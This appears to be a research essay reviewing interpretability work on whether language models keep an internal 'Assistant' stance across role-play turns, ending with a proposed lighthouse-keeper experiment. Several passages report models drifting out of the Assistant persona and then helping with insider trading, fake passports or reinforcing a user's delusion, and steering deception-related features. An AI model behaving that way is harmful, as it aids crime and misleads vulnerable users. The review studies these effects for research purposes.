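A stance might be a general leaning of this kind, since "this is a performance" applies whatever the user asks next. But general leanings carried over only within a narrow range of strengths, and a stored dislike came back as a like unless the researcher had subtracted the opposite preference when recording it. A shift recorded at the lighthouse aside could similarly preserve the subject of AI but not whether the speaker was claiming to be an AI.

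Changing a model's stored states can affect later text even if the prompt stays the same. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that lets a model process a prompt normally, then makes a single change to the keys and values stored at one token position. Later tokens attend to that position, so the change affects the rest of the reply. The same technique could alter what the model stored at "I'm an AI" without changing the transcript, but an effect within one reply would not show that the change lasts into the next turn.

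A model may not quickly turn a steering edit into a state of its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases that had shown a clear effect, subtracting the vector removed the effect unless the vector had stayed in place until late in the network, around blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. The experiment used word tasks and followed the edit through layers, not turns. It suggests that an effect seen while steering throughout a conversation is poor evidence of persistence, because the effect may depend on the vector still being there.

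The multi-turn steering in *Many Are My Names* comes closer to the intervention test, because steering during a user message brought out the Assistant in the reply that followed. A test of persistence would then stop the steering and examine the next reply.

### Drift in simulated conversations

The main evidence on how the signals change between turns comes from conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated in four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They made up five users for each area, such as a physics student who wants help with problem sets or a graduate student struggling with perfectionism. Kimi K2 generated 20 topics for each user, which gave 100 conversations per area, each up to 15 turns long.

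Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user in separate runs, and a person checked that the transcripts looked natural. The three models from the role-play experiments replied without a system prompt, so any movement away from the Assistant began without an assigned role.

For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over all the reply's tokens, then over the conversations that had reached that turn, and projected the result onto the Assistant Axis. The models stayed close to their usual Assistant range in coding conversations, but every model moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations, with every simulated user.

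Llama drifted most in philosophy and least in writing. Gemma drifted somewhat in writing too, probably because some users asked it to write in a particular creative voice, which resembles ordinary role-play.

These curves are averages, so they cannot show how any single conversation changed. If half the conversations dropped suddenly from 3 to −1 at different points between turns 2 and 9, the average would fall smoothly from 3 to 1. The later averages also cover only the conversations that lasted that long. The simulated user had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which could have encouraged it to press harder than most people would.

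A model that responded only to the latest message could also slide gradually if the user revealed a little more distress in each one, so a gradual slide does not require a state that builds up across turns.

### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moved the models along the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used the embeddings to predict the next reply's projection onto the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that projection, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

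The models stayed near the Assistant when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. They moved away when users pressed them to describe their experience, such as what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out". They also moved away when users made emotional confessions or pressed them to reflect on their own workings or adopt an authorial voice.

This pattern favours a signal that each message resets. Let pₜ be the projection at turn t and mₜ the pull of the user's message. In a signal that only accumulates,

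pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + mₜ + noise

the message determines the change, so it should predict the change well and the position poorly. The measurements go the other way. In a signal that resets,

pₜ = mₜ + noise

the message determines the position, while the change also depends on where the last message had left the model. A message with a pull of 1 moves the projection down by 2 if it was at 3, and up by 1 if it was at 0.

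Many signals fall between these extremes, however. Suppose that a fraction c of the old position carries over:

pₜ = c · pₜ₋₁ + mₜ + noise

The table compares the measured values with two invented signals. One keeps none of its previous position from one turn to the next, and the other keeps half. The variance of the noise is 0.54 times that of the messages for the first signal and 0.8 times for the second.

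| Signal | Correlation between consecutive messages | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Invented, c = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Measured on the Assistant Axis | – | 0.53–0.77 | 0.10 |

Both invented signals come close to matching the measurements, although one does not persist between turns and the other persists considerably. When consecutive messages are similar, the latest one also carries information about earlier ones, so a prediction based on it also captures the lasting effects of those earlier messages.

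The simulated user's messages depended on the earlier conversation, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The user responded to what the model had just written and kept to one topic. If the model had drifted into claims about its inner life, the user would ask more about it. A message could therefore predict the model's next position partly because it reflected the previous one.

They did not report the previous position as a predictor alongside the message. Adding it would show whether conversations that receive similar messages still differ according to their previous positions. Even a clear effect would not show whether the model had kept a stance or was responding to earlier text that the embedding of the latest message left out. At most, the results show that the current message matters a great deal to the projection and leave room for a smaller lasting part.

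### Signs that history leaves a mark

Truth readings have passed a version of the history test, since Lampinen and colleagues found different answers to the same questions before and after a conversation about chakras. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports a more general carry-over. It measures how far a model's activations rotate between turns when some behaviour starts or stops, and compares that with the usual angle between the two states:

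ratio = angle of the transition / usual angle between the states

If activations with and without the behaviour usually lie 60 degrees apart, a 40-degree transition has a ratio of 0.67. The ratios were mostly below 1, which the paper interprets as incomplete transitions. In the lighthouse aside, this would mean the Assistant's activations are still shifted towards the keeper's.

Some ratios were close to 1, though, and the paper acknowledges that its geometric measurements may not fully capture the carry-over that appears in the probabilities. Consecutive turns also share most of their context, so details such as the keeper's name, the oil and the missing boat would keep their activations similar even if the change of speaker were complete.

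Without capping, Qwen gradually moved out of the role in the insider-trading conversation from Lu and colleagues. The projection fell as the model began to comply, and fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after enough of these requests it returned to the Assistant's range.

The opening instruction was in the conversation throughout, so its presence alone did not keep the projection low. The user then asked how to obtain a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The practical questions may have moved the model closer to the Assistant before the harmful request. But the passport question was also new, and Qwen might have refused it just as often at the start. Asking it straight after the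 opening instruction would distinguish between these explanations.

Likewise, in the lighthouse conversation, several questions about trimming wicks could move the projection back towards the Assistant before any aside, while the keeper is still explaining.

In another conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening. The projection fell as the user pushed back against Qwen's caution, and it stayed low even after the user mentioned that family members were worried. This looks more like a lasting state, but the user kept developing the theory in the same messages, which could also have kept the projection low. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with activation capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. The capping was active at every token, so the replay shows an effect of the current state. Capping only the first few replies would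 test whether an early change lasts.

### Predicting the next answer

A reading on one turn is somewhat related to behaviour on the next. The distance of a first reply from the Assistant correlated with harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Taken alone, this could mean that the first turn put the model into a state that the harmful request then exposed.

A simpler explanation is that the role prompt, which was still in context when the harmful request arrived, could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. An instruction to play a demon might lead a model to write a first reply far from the Assistant and then to help with a crime. The contrast between the demon and the angel suggests that the instruction matters apart from the projection.

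The design allows a better comparison, because each role answered ten different opening questions. A researcher could hold the prompt constant by looking within a single role, then check whether openings with lower projections led to more harmful answers. The first reply remains in the context on the second turn, so the projection would also have to predict harmful answers better than the text of that reply does.

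### Ten turns of strong feeling

*Many Are My Names* includes a small study of immersion over longer conversations. Qwen-3.7 Max played the user in ten-turn conversations with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which was given a role. Twelve conversations began with emotional messages, and Qwen was instructed to keep up the emotional frame. Another 12 began with neutral messages. At each turn, the researchers recorded the peak of Gemma's feature 133 or Llama's feature 101460.

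Gemma's feature was high from the first emotional turn and stayed at about the same level. It averaged 72% of its role-play mean across prompts and turns, compared with 0.9% in the neutral conversations. Llama's feature started at zero, climbed to its role-play mean by the fourth turn and levelled off. It was also negligible in the neutral conversations. The difference between the emotional and neutral conversations was statistically significant at every turn in both models, except Llama's first turn.

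The immediate response in Gemma partly reflects the choice of prompts. Six of the twelve came from examples in which Gemma had already become theatrical, and the researchers picked the other six because they strongly activated the immersion features. The pilot therefore shows what happens once Gemma has entered this mode, but it provides little evidence of how readily Gemma enters it.

The first message alone did not start Llama's rise, and the length of the conversation cannot explain it, since ten neutral turns had no such effect. The rise could come from a state that builds up over several turns. It could also come from user messages that grew more intense, or from the accumulated emotional text, including Llama's own replies, all of which the model processed again before each new reply.

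In every emotional conversation, the user kept using emotional language. A control would have the user switch after the fourth turn to a plain request, such as how to convert miles to kilometres. If feature 101460 dropped to zero at once, the emotional messages had been sustaining it. If it stayed high for several plain turns, some effect of the earlier conversation had lasted after the emotional messages stopped. Sending the same plain request after four neutral turns would provide the baseline.

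A second control could send the user's fourth emotional message to Llama as an opening message. A high reading would suggest that this message could cause immersion without the build-up. A reading near zero would show that the earlier turns mattered, but not whether Llama had stored a stance from them or was responding to their text.

The behaviour did not always change when the reading was high. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical. Danilov and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms, possibly those for refusal, can override or hide the immersion. They describe the study as a small pilot, and its readings have not yet passed the prediction test.

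### Emotions within a reply and between speakers

Emotion is a useful comparison because a mood can outlast its cause. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained a probe to identify the emotion in a user's message from the activation and position of each token in the model's reply, and tested it on the first 400 tokens. Accuracy declined as the reply went on. Anger and fear remained detectable the longest, while traces of positive emotions soon faded after a brief acknowledgement such as "I am glad to hear that!"

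The wording of the reply could explain much of this persistence. A model answering an angry user may keep a soothing tone for several paragraphs, and a probe could decode the user's anger from that tone at any point. The model can also attend to the angry message throughout its reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, studied emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable system than the open models in most of this research. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, Sofroniew's team found 171 representations of emotion concepts that follow the emotional tone of the conversation and causally influence the model's output. The critique reports only mixed evidence that these representations work as emotions do in animals. They alter the output, but without the wider reorganisation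 of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

*Many Are My Names* also cites the study's finding that activations just before the first word of a reply predict the emotion the reply expresses. Like the boundary features for immersion, these activations forecast the coming reply. A model could compute this forecast from the conversation so far, without carrying a mood from one turn to the next.

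Neither result requires an emotion that belongs to one speaker. If a fear representation became active while the lighthouse keeper watched for the boat, it could reflect his fear, the user's worry or the tone of the scene. To attribute it to the keeper, a researcher would need to compare readings as each character speaks in a scene where they feel differently, such as one with a frightened keeper and a calm visitor. To show that his fear lasts, the researcher would need to see the reading return when he reappears after a cheerful aside, before his words express fear again. Even then, the model might have recovered the fear from his earlier lines.

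## How to test whether an aside marks an internal change

A brief search found no study that measures a model's activations token by token as it steps out of a role and back in. The nearest work, *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), examines the disclaimers that chat models add when users ask about them, such as "I'm just an AI". The wording resembles the lighthouse aside, but the models were not playing characters.

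Maczan tested eight open chat models of up to 9 billion parameters, along with their base versions. Each chat model ran with and without its chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is. On prompts about the model itself, 53% of the chat models' replies contained a disclaimer with the template and 36% without it, compared with 12% for the base models. Claims to feel or wonder rose from 1% to 15% when the template was missing. Every turn of the lighthouse conversation has the template, so the template cannot explain why the aside comes in the third turn, but it may make such an aside more likely throughout.

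Maczan also trained probes to detect disclaimers from a middle-layer activation at a single token. The probes scored a token from a disclaimer higher than one from elsewhere about 82% of the time. A single-token reading can therefore be informative, but it may reflect little more than vocabulary. Maczan notes that disclaimers are easy to recognise from their words, and a human annotator and the judging model agreed on every disclaimer in a sample of 87 replies.

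Steering gives some evidence that a disclaimer direction plays a causal role in producing disclaimers. Across three models, adding the direction raised the rate of disclaimers by an average of 21 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the rate by an average of 15.6. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered the rate by only 10 points, while a random direction lowered it by 25. The subtraction result is therefore convincing only in the Llama and Gemma models.

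Even a perfect disclaimer probe would miss some asides, because a line like "Shall we go on?" is out of character but disclaims nothing. In role-play, feature 133 from *Many Are My Names* comes closest to what is needed, since it stays active over stretches of a character's speech, but Danilov and colleagues did not measure it when the model broke character.

### What an average hides

Averaging over a whole reply dilutes the effect of a short aside. If the keeper speaks for 180 tokens at −1 on the Assistant Axis and the model then adds a 20-token aside at +3, the aside raises the reply's average only from −1 to −0.6. If the averages of ordinary keeper replies typically differ by 0.5, that shift is too small to identify the reply with the aside.

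Recording only the highest value in each reply would catch the +3 but miss a signal that falls during an aside. Feature 133 might drop to zero for those 20 tokens while its peak, somewhere in the keeper's 180 tokens, stayed the same. Danilov and colleagues recorded peaks in their ten-turn conversations, so their figures could not have revealed a short break in immersion. Peak values also omit timing, so they can't show whether a signal changes before the bracket or only after "I'm an AI".

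Readings from single tokens are noisy, but a researcher can line up many asides at their opening brackets and average the readings across conversations at each position. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 4, averaging 100 independent asides reduces the standard error at each position to 0.4. A rise of 4 would then be easy to see, as would the token where it began.

### An aside that someone else wrote

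Developers can prefill a model's reply, which means writing the start of it themselves and letting the model continue. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can distinguish prefilled words from their own. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked on the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

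Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the earlier sentence. He had calculated this vector by taking the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. The transcript did not change, but the model became more likely to accept the word as intended. It also invented reasons for having thought of bread.

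The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with the vector for another random word as a control. It included a check that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the added vector had overwritten it. Adding the matching vector only after the filled-in word, at the question about intention, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared.

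This experiment comes close to the intervention test for persistence, because changing the activations in one turn affected the answer in the next while the words stayed the same. But it concerns a single word, and a fairly simple check of whether that word fits the model's earlier computation could explain the result, without the model representing itself as the speaker. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey describes the abilities in his experiments as highly unreliable. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports a failed attempt to reproduce his introspection findings in a large open model. A similar test would first require checking that the chosen model answers that pasted words were not its own.

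A researcher could paste "(Stepping out of the story: I'm an AI. Shall we go on?)" into the third lighthouse reply and then ask the model whether it had meant to say it. The aside has to go where the model would seldom have written one, just as Lindsey's method works because the model was very unlikely to choose "bread" in that context. Activations depend only on the text and the weights, so copying a spontaneous aside back into its original place in the transcript would reproduce the same activations, and the researcher couldn't tell from them who had typed the words.

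### An aside that is part of the performance

Suppose the user had asked for an experimental story in which an AI interrupts the keeper's lines with a bracketed confession. The third reply could be identical to the original one, but the confession would now be part of the script. Even if it were true of the model, that would not make it a report of the model's state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious and one that denies it.

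In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues tried to distinguish performance from sincere report by steering features related to deception and role-play. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, let it respond, and then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. In each of 50 trials per condition, they turned two to four features up or down together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and 16% when they amplified them.

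Berg and colleagues also steered six features separately and found the same pattern. One was labeled "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona", and another concerned instructions to keep up a role by concealing the model's artificial nature. If the claims of consciousness were role-play, turning up these features should make the claims more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be role-playing when they deny having experiences. If so, "I'm an AI" in the lighthouse aside could be a performance too, like the keeper's talk of oil.

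The argument relies heavily on the feature labels, but steering a feature can have effects that its label does not predict. For example, strongly steering a feature that is active on instructions to conceal an artificial nature might bring up the subject of being artificial and trigger the disclaimer that developers trained into the model. That would produce the observed denials without any hidden performance. Similar features are also hard to tell apart, and steering effects can vary with layer and strength.

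Berg and colleagues have some evidence that the features affect honesty more generally. On 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Both scores come from steered conditions, so amplification may have made the answers worse without suppression improving them. After three other kinds of prompt, the model made no claims of consciousness whichever way the researchers steered the features, so the features do not produce such claims in every context.

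Berg and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could imitate the way people describe their experiences without representing the imitation as role-play, in which case role-play features would miss it. Similarly, a model can reproduce a familiar bracketed disclaimer without either stepping out of a role or representing a performance, so an inactive "role-play" feature would not show that the aside was sincere.

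A better check would compare the same aside under two sets of instructions. A feature that represents performing should stay active when the user has scripted the aside and become less active when the model drops the character without being told to. Researchers could then base the feature's name on this difference as well as on the passages that activate it most.

### Characters who can say the same words

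A character who knows he is fictional can break the fourth wall while staying in character. He might say, "You wrote me a boat, and then you forgot to send it." An internal signal that responds to statements about the fiction should change at this line, but a signal that tracks who is speaking should not.

This case also complicates the labelling of examples. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models keep to their assigned roles. Its rule for a hostile game character counts it as a clear breach to acknowledge that the interaction is a game or a fiction, or to discuss prompts or safety rules. The rule would work well for the original keeper but would wrongly mark the self-aware one as out of character. Researchers would need to record separately whether a line mentions the fiction and whether the assigned character could have said it.

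The keeper could be replaced with Beacon, an AI assistant that runs an automated lighthouse in 2150. During a rescue drill, Beacon tells a ship's crew, "I'm an AI. Shall we go on?" The Assistant might say the same words to the user a turn later. The disclaimer probe would probably respond to both, and the model's position on the Assistant Axis might barely change between them, since Beacon is already close to the default Assistant. Features for being an AI would not help much either, because they were also active when Gemma played a robot.

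Beacon and the Assistant still differ in what they know about their situation. Beacon has a lamp, a crew to advise and a maker who exists only in the story, whereas the Assistant has a real developer and a user who asked for the role-play. A probe should be trained on other pairs of fictional and actual assistants, with the phrase "I'm an AI" equally common for both kinds. If it still separated Beacon's line from the Assistant's, it would be detecting more than the claim to be an AI.

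### A change with no aside

The model might also change its stance without an aside. But if the keeper answered a question about wicks in plain modern English, a rise along the Assistant Axis could reflect only the change in style.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a way to look for unspoken changes of this kind. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model say, now or later. In simplified form,

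J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The matrix J estimates how a small change to the activation at token t would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. The model's own matrix W converts a final-layer activation into word scores. The averaging is meant to pick out ideas the model is ready to put into words, even if they do not appear in the current reply.

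When a post-trained Claude model plays a character other than Claude, the lens shows the word "fictional" in its activations. It also shows "BUT" when someone has prefilled a reply that goes against the model's preferences. Neither word has to appear in the text. If "fictional" ranked highly throughout the lighthouse keeper's lines, this would suggest that the model represents the exchange as fiction while speaking in character. A change in that ranking during the plain answer about wicks could reveal a shift that isn't clear from the text.

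Still, "fictional" could describe the character, the scene or the whole situation. The lens also finds "fictional" when models represent a safety test as fake, with no role-play involved. To write good fiction, a model might need to represent that it is fiction whether or not an Assistant is playing the part. The lens also mainly finds ideas that correspond to single tokens. Its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the network and mostly show the next word in the last few layers, so the middle layers would be the most useful for the lighthouse conversation.

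The method does not require access to Claude. Lens readings are publicly available for some open models, and Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in his commentary on the work.

### One experiment

A single experiment could cover most of these cases. The researcher would begin by running many lighthouse conversations and collecting the asides that the model writes without being asked. If asides appear in 2% of replies, 10,000 replies would provide about 200. The researcher would then put each aside, word for word, into matched conversations:

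| Condition | Opening request | Third reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | play a lighthouse keeper | the model's own aside |
| Pasted | play the keeper and stay in the story throughout | the same words, inserted by the researcher |
| Scripted | play the keeper, with one bracketed interruption by an AI | the same words |
| Plain control | each of the three requests above, in separate copies | the keeper speaking plain modern English, at the same length |

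Before inserting anything in the pasted condition, the researcher would generate the third reply 100 times to confirm that the model seldom breaks character at that point. The scripted request should describe the interruption without quoting it, because repeated words could affect the activations.

Each opening request needs its own plain control because the request may shift the signals. Suppose that under the ordinary request, the aside projects to 3 and the plain control to −1, a difference of 4. Under the request to stay in the story, the values are 2 and −1.5, a difference of 3.5. The 0.5 gap between these differences is the part of the response that depends on whether the context made an aside likely. A signal that rises as much for the plain control as for the aside is probably responding to style.

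The researcher should take readings from the user's third message through every token of the aside. Using other role-plays, the researcher should choose beforehand which signals to read, including the Assistant Axis, a candidate feature for performing and the lens ranking of "fictional". For the prediction test, a second language model could estimate the chance of an aside from the transcript alone.

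After the aside, the user says, "Yes, go on," and the fourth reply is the same in every condition, "There is oil for nine nights more." Any difference in the readings at these words must come from earlier in the conversation. The share of the change that remains is

(after aside − after control) / (during aside − during control)

If the signal is at 3 during the aside and −0.2 afterwards, while the control is at −1 both times, the share is 0.8/4, or 20%.

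The user then asks, "What is the quickest way to get word to the mainland?" The question mentions neither AI nor the story. A keeper in 1850 would suggest a signal or a passing boat, so an answer about telephones would show that the model had stopped speaking from within the scene. The researcher can generate 100 answers in each condition, count how many leave the scene, and compare that rate with the readings.

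For the intervention, the researcher would keep the text fixed and change the activations only during the aside:

h ← h − (h · v − c)v

Here v is the signal's direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the control's average projection. If c is −1, an activation that projects to 3 would move to −1. The intervention stops at the closing bracket, so at later tokens the model processes the same words but uses the altered stored results. Suppose out-of-story answers make up 30% after the aside and 10% after the control, and the intervention lowers the 30% to 12%. It has then removed 18 of the 20 percentage points that the aside added. A change of the same size in a random direction should remove far fewer.

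The researcher must check that the signal stays low in later layers. The network could restore it from the words "I'm an AI", which are still in the context, and unchanged later answers would then be weak evidence that the signal has no effect. The reverse intervention avoids this problem by adding the signal to the plain control, which has no aside. If out-of-story answers rose from 10% towards 30%, an internal change would have influenced a later turn without an aside in the text.

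Two further interventions would need separate copies of the conversation. In one, the researcher lowers the Assistant signal during the keeper's lines, then has the user ask the model to stop the story. In the other, the researcher adds the signal before the pasted aside and asks the model whether it meant to step out of character. If it says yes more often than when the researcher adds a random vector instead, Lindsey's result for single words would extend to a change of speaker.

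### What each account predicts

The table shows what to expect if the Assistant is an actor playing the keeper, if the keeper replaces the Assistant, or if there is no persistent speaker and the signals only track the words.

| Measurement | Assistant as actor | Keeper as replacement | No standing speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's lines | Assistant and performing signals both present | Assistant signal low | signals match the keeper's wording |
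| Spontaneous aside | performing signal falls, Assistant signal stays | Assistant signal rises at or just before the bracket | signals change with the words |
| Same aside, pasted | performing signal falls only after the first words | Assistant signal rises only after the first words | much the same as the spontaneous aside |
| Same aside, scripted | performing signal stays high | Assistant signal stays low | much the same as the spontaneous aside |
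| Later neutral question | answer from 1850, Assistant signal still present | answer from 1850, Assistant signal low again | answer follows from the text |
| Assistant signal lowered in the keeper's lines | model is less able to stop when asked | little effect | little effect |
| Aside's shift added to the plain control | performance weakens on later turns | Assistant may return on later turns | effect ends soon after the intervention |

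The most informative comparison is between the spontaneous and scripted asides. If identical words produced the same readings in both, that would suggest the signals follow the wording. If the readings differed, the researcher would still have to use the plain controls to rule out a direct effect of the opening request.

Several plausible results would not show which account is right. An Assistant signal that rose during every aside and fell straight afterwards would fit replacement, but it could also be a response to the words "I'm an AI". A rise just before the bracket could mean that the Assistant is returning or that the network is predicting a bracket. If the keeper's lines contained a weak Assistant signal, the Assistant might be playing him, or the two might just share some features. Answering the neutral question as if it were 1850 would fit all three accounts, since an actor can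 resume the part, a replaced Assistant can disappear again, and the text still makes a lighthouse keeper's reply likely.

A failed intervention would also be inconclusive, because other directions could carry the same information. A successful intervention on the plain control would be evidence that the signal does more than follow the words. But it would not show whether the Assistant had been playing the keeper or had been replaced by the keeper, since pushing the model towards the Assistant could make an actor drop the part or bring back an absent Assistant. To separate these possibilities, the researcher would need to know whether the Assistant signal was already present during the keeper's lines and whether the model's ability to stop when asked depended on that signal.
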